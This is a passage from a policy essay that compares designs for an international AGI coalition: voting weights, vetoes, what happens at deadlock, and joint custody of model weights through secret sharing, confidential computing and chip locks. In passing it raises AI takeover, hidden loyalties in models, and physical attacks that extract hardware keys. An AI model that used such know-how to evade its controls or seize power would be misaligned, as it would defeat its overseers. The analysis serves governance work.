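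The timing is also less favourable than in 1964, when everyone expected the American lead to shrink and the Europeans could wait for a better deal. A lead in AGI might instead grow very quickly. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years would be far too long in a fast intelligence explosion. The country in charge could have a decisive strategic advantage before the talks began, and the other members would then depend on its goodwill.

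The end of Intelsat's monopoly did no great harm, since customers got cheaper calls. But a coalition that aims to prevent dangerous AI development can't accept competitors as readily.

Some differences do favour a coalition on AI. The United States could build satellites without its allies, but it relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines used to make them. This gives allies more to bargain with, though it could also slow negotiations. The possible gains are also much larger. Forethought put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion in 2025 and the AI market at more than $600 billion, so even a small share might be worth joining for. But the American government started from a stronger position in satellites than it has in AI, as it also did with the bomb in 1946. It controlled all of the country's rockets in the 1960s and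 had developed much of the early satellite technology.

### Foreign shareholders

Bostrom would leave the companies in charge and let people and governments around the world invest in them. In one version of his "open global investment" model, a single American company develops AGI with government support. Anyone may buy ordinary shares, but only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI may hold shares with more votes. Foreign governments can also invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Another version has several such companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the versions.

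He relies on property law because people have tested it for centuries, while any treaty organisation for AGI would be new. Wealthy and influential investors in many countries would have personal reasons to oppose a seizure. Private money would also pay for the training runs, which many governments might struggle to afford.

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a purely American public project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. But a coalition would also be more equal than an American project. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's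 people, and if only those people had stakes, all equal, the coefficient would be about 0.91.

A larger weakness is that shares can give foreigners part of the profits but no assurance about what the system will do or who may use it. Under the American government's order against Anthropic in June, a foreign shareholder would have kept their shares but lost access like everyone else. Bostrom expects that the host government might restrict sales in this way, and that rivals such as China would therefore keep their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency.

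Corporate law is also a poor fit for a company that becomes more powerful than states. MacAskill and Hadshar warn in Forethought's note on world government that a chief executive with a loyal AGI could outwit or ignore the board. Bostrom mainly intends his model for the period before full-fledged superintelligence. Its great advantage for that period is that it could begin at once, but it leaves open who takes control afterwards.

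### A coalition that builds nothing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject all these ways of building a superintelligence for now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that nobody yet knows how to align one, whoever owns it. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts development everywhere, including in their own countries, possibly for decades.

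The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that MAGIC's designers suggested in 2023. By 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained with about four times that much computation. The coalition would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence, and would monitor chips to check compliance. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some of AI's benefits and that the United States would give up its lead.

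They don't rule out a joint project forever. Their possible conditions for ending the halt include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and a globally monitored development project. In practice, they disagree with MAGIC about what should happen in the meantime. A laboratory that keeps working might learn how to make powerful systems safe, and would be ready if the ban broke down. But its members could also use it to build superintelligence too early, and a government that broke the treaty would know where the laboratory was and could try to seize it.

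| Design | Owner | Builder | Must others stop? | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | Its own scientists | Yes, everywhere | All members |
| CERN-style safety laboratory | Member states | Its own scientists | No | Researchers and AI developers |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, with companies as minority investors | Companies under contract | Members must; others get benefits if they do | Members and countries in good standing |
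| UN project | UN members | Not settled | Only under a separate ban | In principle, every country |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company itself | Only if governments suppress rivals | Customers, shareholders and tax authorities |
| MIRI's halt | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, including the coalition | Existing AI stays in use |

### One project or several

The first argument for a monopoly is that it would reduce racing, since a developer without close rivals has more room to pause. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of slower development, according to The Indian Express, but either company would take a commercial risk by slowing down alone.

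Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the gain would be so large. Regulation could slow several companies at once, and competitors have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems. Merging Western projects would also leave the race with China in place. Combining their chips might lengthen the West's lead, but China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. The argument about racing is therefore much stronger for a project that includes China, or comes with an enforceable ban, than for a purely Western one.

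A monopoly also has a security advantage because it gives thieves fewer targets, and they need to succeed only once. Suppose they have a 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of three projects. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% risk. But it would be a more valuable target, and the advantage would disappear if stronger attacks pushed its risk above 27%. Forethought expects that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would try harder, and is unsure which effect would be larger.

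The strongest argument against a monopoly is the power it gives to whoever runs it. With no competitors, fewer outside experts could detect a hidden loyalty or other misconduct. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. The owners could let many companies adapt the models and compete to sell them, but they could later end that policy. *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having even a few projects would considerably reduce the concern.

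A monopoly also has only one chance to get alignment right, because no other laboratory would have an independent system that might reveal a hidden flaw in its method. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. This would bring in different ideas without a commercial race, but it would do little to reduce the concentration of power if the laboratories all answered to the same board.

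International ownership also slows decisions. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to mistakes that end in an AI takeover. Bostrom compares a rapid intelligence explosion to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement as events change. Nine governments could delegate such decisions to a director, but the director would then hold much of the power they had meant to share.

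Forethought's 2024 note concludes that centralising Western development is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. MacAskill's 2026 plan tentatively favours an international monopoly. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier note assumes a project closely tied to the American government, while MacAskill wants other countries to restrain that government. He still lists concentrated power among his main doubts. The earlier note also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances, which a treaty with nine signatures leaves unresolved.

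If AI progresses gradually, several regulated companies are probably safer than a monopoly, because customers, governments and competitors will have time to correct mistakes. If an intelligence explosion is fast and lasts long enough, one project may end up in command even if there were several at the start. A coalition would then be replacing an accidental monopoly with a planned one. Governments cannot yet know which will happen, so creating the monopoly now would mean accepting its dangers for a benefit that may never come. It makes more sense to work out the terms in advance and keep them ready in case AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Those terms would have to let the other members block the largest one on the most important decisions. Otherwise, the United States would control the monopoly and the other members would only be investors in it.

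## Votes, weights and vetoes

A government that joins a coalition accepts that it will sometimes lose a vote. Small countries usually accept this because staying out would be worse for them. A great power can often manage alone, so before joining it asks for the power to veto decisions that the others support. The coalition may lose its most important member if it refuses, but if it agrees, it can't act against that member even when the member breaks the rules. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, which makes it both the country that a coalition on superintelligence most needs and the one best placed to take the system for itself.

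### The Security Council's veto

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the other ten members serve two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs nine votes from any of the members. Every other decision also needs nine votes, but any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining doesn't count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a decision through without endorsing it.

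The governments that wrote this rule wanted to avoid that of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which let any member of its Council block action. The United States had also never joined the League. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how the great powers argued in 1945 that nobody could expect them to act on decisions they had opposed. When smaller countries objected, the American senator Tom Connally warned their delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy. The smaller countries gave way, and none of the five powers has left the UN since.

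By April 7, 2026, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Russia and China jointly vetoed another draft in September and Russia vetoed one alone in October, bringing the total to at least 323. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989.

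Permanent members have repeatedly used the veto to protect themselves. *Security Council*, from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, lists vetoes by Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, by the Soviet Union over Hungary five days later, by the United States over Grenada in 1983 and by Russia over Ukraine in February 2022. In each case the member had just sent troops into the country concerned or was about to. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

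Members also protect their partners. The United States has most often used its veto on behalf of Israel. In April 2026 Russia and China blocked a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz that Iran's ambassador described as punishing the victim (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026). Sixty vetoes have kept countries out of the UN. The Soviet Union cast 51 of these, mostly before 1962, because it thought Western governments were unfairly excluding its allies (Sievers and Daws, *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, 2025). These counts exclude drafts that governments never put to a vote because they expected a veto.

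A good argument for the veto is that it stops the other members from committing the UN to a war against a great power. A Council vote against Russia in 2022 would not have made Russian troops go home. When a veto blocks the Council, its members can still impose sanctions or send weapons on their own. But members of an AI coalition would have given up their separate frontier projects, so they would have fewer ways to act on their own if the coalition were blocked.

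### Ways around a veto

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the UN General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which allows it to take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Any nine Council members can refer the matter to the Assembly, and the permanent members cannot veto the referral because it is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call a session. Each country has one vote, and the Assembly can recommend measures, including armed force, by two thirds of the members present and voting.

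The Council has used this procedure eight times and the Assembly five, by Security Council Report's count. The Assembly has recommended force only once, in Korea in 1951, and scholars disagree about whether it was merely endorsing a decision the Council had already made. After Russia's veto in February 2022, the Council referred Ukraine to the Assembly, which deplored the invasion and later recommended a register of war damage. The Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, and Russia did not withdraw.

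Since 2022 the Assembly has also normally met within ten working days of a veto to debate it. Permanent members don't have to speak there, though all those that cast vetoes up to the end of 2025 did. The publicity hasn't obviously discouraged vetoes, which stopped seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. On October 1, 2026, the Assembly discussed the Russian and Chinese veto of a panel of experts on Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Russia cast its next veto four weeks later.

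UN members can't abolish the Security Council veto by a vote alone, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter. A coalition on AI should expect its first rules to be just as hard to change if every privileged member can block amendments. Like the UN General Assembly, a wider group of countries could make recommendations when the coalition's board is stuck, but these would have little effect unless the people running the machines had instructions to follow them.

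### Weighted votes and a council of two

Intelsat based each country's share of the votes on its estimated use of the system, which the founders worked out from telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, including those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. Limits on new members' votes guaranteed that it would always keep at least 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5%, according to Forethought's history. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least four percentage points had to come from Europe.

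For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could supply that much together, so European governments could delay a launch for two months but couldn't stop it unless another ally sided with them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The rules may seldom have mattered, or members may have settled because they knew who would win a vote.

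The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives the United States a veto through its voting threshold, without naming the country in its rules. The Fund's most important decisions, such as changes to members' financial shares, need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%. No other country can block them alone. In principle, a threshold is more flexible than a named veto, because a country loses its power if its share falls far enough, without any amendment. But members can also move the threshold. In the 1970s, as the American share fell towards 20%, they agreed to raise the majority for amending the Fund's rules from 80% to 85%, preserving the American veto. The veto can also cause long delays. The Fund's governors agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress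 had approved it.

Scher and colleagues would give both leading AI powers a veto over their proposed halt to superintelligence development. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would act only by consensus. Either country could also overrule the technical body that tracks chips and supervises training. The council could admit more members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Adding members would make consensus harder to reach. If each member independently has a 90% chance of approving a sensible change, two members will both approve it 81% of the time, but nine will all approve it only 39% of the time. If only six of the nine had to approve, the change would pass 99% of the time.

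A council of two still has the Security Council's basic weakness. As drafted, Article III requires the council to approve challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to check compliance independently.

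### Who could outvote whom in an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI ties votes to equity: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders combined, 10% for non-members in good standing and 23% for later buyers. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Forethought accepts this because it makes American membership more feasible and speeds up decisions.

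Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the system, what limits apply to its model specification, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. The United States can block any of them alone, because everyone else has at most 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block them, so the four that Forethought chose for their role in the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could do so together. Even with the support of all four of its intelligence partners, the United States would need one of these countries to reach six founders.

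How much the two-thirds vote adds to this depends on who holds the shares. If all equity carries votes and the eight smaller founders hold 1.875% each, the United States and all eight would together have 67.0%, just above the required 66.7%. With only seven of them, the United States would have 65.1% and would need the rest from later buyers or countries in good standing.

Companies that buy equity get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the body counted only voting shares, the United States' 52% would become 67.5% of the vote, giving it a two-thirds majority by itself. It would reach two-thirds once companies held 22 of the 23 points. It would also have that majority at the start, before anyone bought the shares that the project would sell later in stages. It is unclear whether countries in good standing would vote, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit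 for members.

| Whose equity carries votes | Points that count | US share | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points, for example all eight other founders |
| Founders and later buyers, all of them governments | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

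The founder count is therefore the only dependable check on the United States, and the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits it. Under the draft, a major decision needs only two thirds of the votes. If all equity votes, the United States and the later buyers would together have 75%, so they could change the limits on the model specification and amend the treaty even if all eight other founders objected. In the table's last two cases, the United States could do both alone. The omission looks like a mistake, because according to the main text, American power faces meaningful constraints on major decisions.

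The draft's list of major decisions also omits the appointment of the project's director and changes to the compute threshold above which members need permission to train a model. It covers when to deploy a model, but the project could use a powerful system internally for months without deploying it. By default, the United States would settle all these questions alone. The draft doesn't specify who decides whether a question is major, and if a simple majority decides, the United States would settle that alone too.

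Enforcement is on the list, but the United States could block any penalty against itself. The coalition could prevent this by barring members from voting on their own violations. A penalty against the United States would then need 32 points, two thirds of the remaining 48. Baruch demanded a similar rule in 1946, when the United States expected it to apply mainly to others. A government that owned most of the project would be less likely to accept it.

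### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three members have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, and decisions need a majority. Any two can win together and none can win alone, so the member with 2% is as powerful as the others.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that would win a vote. A member is critical to a combination if the combination would lose without it. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

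Each member of the Security Council has one of fifteen votes, or 6.7%. Leaving abstentions aside, a winning combination must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such combinations, and each permanent member is critical to all of them, meaning that the combination would fail without it. An elected member is critical only when exactly three other elected members vote in favour, which happens in 84 combinations. Adding these counts for all fifteen members gives 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. A member's index is its share of that total, which is 16.7% for a permanent member and 1.7% for an elected one. The permanent member's index is therefore about ten times as large, although each has one vote.

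The same calculation shows how the founder count changes voting power in an Intelsat for AGI. If only the founders vote, the United States has an index of 100% on ordinary decisions and the other eight have zero, because their combined 22% of the votes never affects the outcome. On major decisions with the founder count, a winning combination must include the United States and at least five of the other eight. There are 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 such combinations, and the United States is critical to all of them. Each other founder is critical to the 35 in which exactly four of the remaining seven also agree. The founders are therefore critical 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 times in total, which gives the United States an index of 24.9% and each of the others 9.4%. Without the founder count, the United States would again have 100% and the others zero.

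The effect is smaller but still large when all equity carries votes. If the later buyers vote as one bloc and the countries in good standing as another, each smaller founder has an index of 8.1% with the founder count and 1.6% without it.

The index is only a rough measure of power. It treats every combination as equally likely, although close allies often vote together. Nothing can pass without the United States, whereas any one of the other founders could stop only 35 of the 93 winning combinations by changing sides, and the American index of 24.9% doesn't show this difference. The index also leaves out pressure outside the meeting, so a government that depends on American troops may have a critical vote and still cast it as Washington wishes.

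### What happens when no vote passes

When a vote deadlocks, the outcome depends on the rules already in place. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes a Security Council meeting on October 30, 2026, about a 35-year-old UN peacekeeping mission. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have closed the mission at the end of April 2027. A Russian draft to extend it for a year then won only three votes. Either draft would have kept the mission going for at least six months, but neither passed, so its mandate ran out the next day.

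Opponents of inspection can easily end a mandate that expires by vetoing its renewal. In September 2026, eleven Council members voted to extend the work of the experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). In 2024, a Russian veto ended fourteen years of expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way. A coalition's inspection mandate would be more secure if it continued until members voted to end it.

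The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return without a Security Council vote. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, a participant could complain that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could no longer protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid and insist that the sanctions ended for good that October. A year later, the Council still hadn't agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee, which could do no work, and Russia and China had turned down eight candidates for the panel of experts. The great powers could not veto the return of sanctions, but they could still obstruct the people who had to carry them out.

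For a superintelligence, the best default when members can't agree depends on the decision. If they can't agree to release a model's weights, the weights should stay secret, because nobody can take them back. If they can't agree to deploy a new model, it should likewise stay in the laboratory. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a deadlock leaves the halt in place, which suits the agreement's purpose. But a compute limit that the United States and China can't agree to lower would become less strict every year as training methods improve.

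A system already in use is a harder case because it keeps running unless someone decides to stop it. The coalition could make the system's permission to operate expire unless members regularly renew it, but then a minority could threaten to shut down a system that hospitals and power grids depend on. Expiry dates make more sense for new or dangerous uses.

Appointments can fail too. On November 30, 2026, the Security Council held its tenth informal vote on the next UN Secretary-General, and at least one permanent member opposed each of the eight candidates, according to Kommersant's *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик* (2026). The United States and Russia both opposed Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, apparently for opposite reasons. The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026) reported that Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates faced only one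 such objection, but one is enough to block a candidate. With a month left in the current Secretary-General's term, the UN might start 2027 without a leader. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose could have the same problem, since the United States and China would have to agree on a director-general for its technical body every four years. Letting the incumbent stay until a successor takes over would at least avoid a vacancy.

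Intelsat for AGI sets a deadline for members to agree on permanent terms but leaves out the plan's most important default, which is what happens if they miss it. If the temporary terms continue, the United States can keep its 52% share by rejecting every alternative. If the treaty lapses, the country with the most machines on its territory gains the most. A better default would give the United States a reason to negotiate by automatically reducing its share, perhaps to the 40% at which Intelsat capped it in 1973, unless the members agreed on something else.

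### Emergencies

A dangerous development during an intelligence explosion might require a response before representatives of nine governments could consult their capitals. Scher and colleagues would let the director-general immediately change the limits on training, computer clusters and research if waiting posed a security risk. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved them. This allows a fast response without giving an official permanent power over governments, but it would be of little use if the post were vacant.

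The Intelsat for AGI plan has no separate voting rule for emergencies. Stopping a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so it would presumably need a simple majority. The other members couldn't outvote the United States to stop a run, even if all of them saw a danger. MacAskill relies instead on switches that would let the founders' leaders shut down the data centres.

Requiring more votes to order a pause reduces false alarms but makes the coalition more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine founders independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger and a 5% chance each month of raising a false alarm. If one founder can order a pause, the coalition will almost never miss a danger, but it has a 37% chance of a needless pause each month. If three must agree, the risk of a needless pause falls to 0.8% and the coalition still catches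 97.5% of real dangers. If six must agree, as for a major decision, it catches only 48%. In practice, governments that share intelligence will often make the same mistakes, so a rule of three would do less well than this. But it still makes sense to require fewer votes to stop the system than to restart it.

A pause ordered by a minority would need a time limit, since three members could otherwise hold up the project until they got concessions on something else. Thirty days might be reasonable for a project six months ahead of its nearest rival, as long as the same members couldn't order one pause after another.

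### Why votes might be fixed in advance

MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively recommend that the coalition fix each country's voting power before AGI arrives. Forethought's note on world government explains that populations could then grow very quickly, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take control. A country of 5 million people would pass 5 billion after ten doublings.

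Votes based on usage or new investment would have a similar flaw. Telephone traffic was a fairly harmless basis for Intelsat's votes, because heavier telephone use would not let a country dominate the world. But a country whose economy grew rapidly with AI could use more of the system and buy more of its equity, and so gain still more control over it.

Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but MacAskill and Hadshar reject it because around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They prefer weights that reflect countries' sizes, but admit that fixed weights could become very unfair if populations later change greatly. Such unfairness can last for decades. Britain and France still have the Security Council vetoes they received in 1945, while India, with more than 1.4 billion people, has none.

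Fixed vote shares with an expiry date are probably the best compromise, as long as the largest member doesn't benefit from letting the deadline pass. Even then, the new shares would take effect only if the country hosting most of the machines accepted them or the other members could make it comply.

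## Joint custody of the model and its computers

Outvoting the country that hosts the data centres achieves little if that country can send in soldiers and keep the system running for itself. Under joint custody, no member can run the system without the others, and the others can stop the system if one member tries. This requires the coalition to share control of the weights, the chips, the electricity, the staff and the knowledge of how to train such a model.

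The model's weights are easier to steal than the chips or power stations it runs on. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under three minutes. Chips are harder to copy, and a government that seized them would eventually need replacements from abroad. But the chips and power stations have to be in some country, and that country can cut the power at any time or keep it on after the other members have asked for a shutdown.

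Staff and their knowledge are even harder to share. In a crisis, engineers may side with their own government or be forced to. A host that lost access to the weights but kept the engineers, the training data and enough chips could train a similar model, perhaps within months. Guarding the weights would therefore only delay a determined host, though a few months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion.

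### Splitting a key among governments

The standard tool for joint custody of information is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose three governments want to protect the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They pick a random slope, here 3, and calculate 7 + 3x modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3 this gives 10, 2 and 5, and each government receives one of these values as its share. The first two governments can find the slope by subtracting the first share from the second, which gives 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the first share to get 7, the value at x = 0.

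The first government can't recover the secret alone, because its share of 10 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities, each equally likely. To require six of nine governments, the members would replace the line with a curve that has five random coefficients. Any six governments could then combine their shares to determine the curve, but five would learn nothing about the secret.

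In practice the members would encrypt the weights and divide only the key, which is a large number, among themselves. Each could then store a full copy of the encrypted file. Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI would give each founder a part of the encrypted weights and let two thirds of the founders unlock them. If each founder held a different ninth of the file, all nine would have to cooperate, and any one of them could destroy the model by losing its piece. Dividing the key so that any two thirds of the founders can reconstruct it avoids both problems.

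Encryption also has to begin during training, because otherwise the company will have a readable copy of the model before the governments lock it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights as the model trains. Researchers could train and test the model on those chips, but they couldn't use it outside approved facilities until an oversight body issued a key.

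### A running model has to be readable somewhere

Secret sharing protects a model in storage, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run it, so the governments have to release the key to a machine in one country. That country could then seize the machine. The governments can't easily take the key back after each use, because machines in a large data centre fail constantly and have to reload the weights. Some device on the site must therefore keep the key.

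Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded, and the members could check this before releasing their key.

The protection now slows computers fairly little, and a coalition could tolerate even the largest slowdown reported here. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on one machine with eight recent Nvidia chips. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed when running models and 10–13% when training them, while a badly configured one lost 30–40%. Both researchers work at the firm Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM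 Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% on an older Nvidia chip, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users of that chip waited 21–30% longer for answers.

The more serious problem is that the technique does not reliably protect against the government that houses the computers. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's version is designed to guard against the software operator but relies on whoever physically houses the machine not to tamper with the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers. They could then pass Nvidia's attestation while running a workload with no protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced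 no fix because the company considers physical attacks outside the scope of its product. Intel (2025) took the same position.

Confidential computing also requires members to trust the manufacturer, which in AMD's case means trusting its chips, keys and internal software. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, and a US government that planned to seize the model could order them to help. Confidential computing would still be useful against spies and dishonest technicians, but it can't be the other members' main defence against the United States.

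### Computing without decrypting

Cryptographers also know how to run a model without assembling its weights in one place. In homomorphic encryption, one computer works directly on encrypted numbers. In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless by itself, and they exchange messages to compute the answer. If the founders' computers ran the model together in this way, seizing one country's machines would not yield the weights.

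*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 such systems. The largest model anyone had run under standard protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while leading public models have about a trillion. The paper estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours to produce one token (a word or part of a word), compared with a few hundredths of a second for an unprotected model. Even at the fastest estimated rate, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours.

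Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed also assume that every participant follows the agreed procedure, even if it tries to learn more than it should. A government seizing a superintelligence will not follow the procedure, and protecting against active cheating takes more computation. These methods could help members sign approvals or manage keys, which takes very little computation, but nobody can run a frontier model with them at a useful speed.

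A cruder approach divides the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes splitting the weights between two data centres, so that every answer has to pass through both. A country that hosted only one of them could not run the model. The missing part could be as small as a single layer, but a host that had everything else could probably train a replacement for a small part. A fairly even division would be safer, though it would make the system slower and let a failure at either site stop both.

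### Locks built into the chips

Another option is to build chips that reject commands approved by only one government. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The second processor could require several states' approval for a large training run, or encrypt any weights leaving the case so that only approved chips can decrypt them. Trying to open the case would erase its keys and could also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but acknowledge unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to be less secure.

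A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes how several governments could jointly control the locks. All the main powers would sign each set of rules, which would expire after a period such as three months. Chips without a valid set would stop working. Any signatory could then threaten to disable the others' chips by refusing to renew the rules, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing ones. For blocs that distrust each other, they suggest that each chip have two checking processors, one made by each side, and work only when both agree.

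The governments would also need to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But they note that a thief may need only one altered device to extract a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore protects much better against a large secret training run than against theft of the weights.

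Such locks could also strengthen the country the coalition most needs to restrain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that remote shutdown and location locks concentrate control in the few states that produce chips, above all the United States. The other founders would therefore need to help design the locks and inspect their production, as well as vote on the rules.

### Who could unlock an Intelsat for AGI

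The Intelsat for AGI plan requires six of the nine founders to unlock the weights. Any six of the United States' eight allies in the project could therefore decrypt the model against American wishes, even though the United States can block any major decision on the board, including a release of the weights. The six would also have somewhere to run the model, since half of the project's computers would be outside American territory.

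The founders could make the lock match the board's rules by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it. The United States would hold one number, and the other eight founders would share the second so that any five of them could recover it. If the key were 7, the United States might hold 4 and the others would share 3. Nobody could then unlock the weights without the United States and five other founders.

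This arrangement would be tidier but would remove a useful protection. If the United States seized its half of the data centres, the other founders could no longer unlock their own copies, and the United States would have the only working superintelligence. Under the six-of-nine rule, they could start a second copy on the remaining computers, so the United States would gain less from a seizure. Forethought says the weights should be encrypted to guard against an American defection, and the six-of-nine rule does this better. The United States would probably insist on the tidier arrangement, because it would not want to pay for more than half of a system that its allies could run without it.

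The draft treaty in Forethought's plan requires only that the other half of the computers be in one or more founding countries, so all of it could end up in Britain. If the eight smaller founders divided it equally, each would host 6.25% of the total. A small founder that seized its own site might obtain the weights but would have little computing power to use them, while the United States would have half the total if it did the same. Spreading out the computers therefore restrains the small hosts much more than it restrains the United States.

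Training a model in several countries at once is becoming more practical, though Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, caution that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. Usually, each site trains a complete copy of the model and periodically combines its results with those of the other sites. This makes the project less dependent on one host, but every host then has a complete set of weights it could seize.

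### Kill switches

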